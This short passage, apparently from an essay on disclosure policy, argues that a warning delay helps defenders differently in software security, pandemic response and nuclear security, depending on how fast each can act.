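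The value of a short delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company that learns of a flaw a month before attackers do can often fix it in that time. A month's warning of a new pathogen would help less, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop. In the nuclear case, defenders mostly guard and reduce stocks of uranium and plutonium, which they can do whether or not anyone has published a weapon design.
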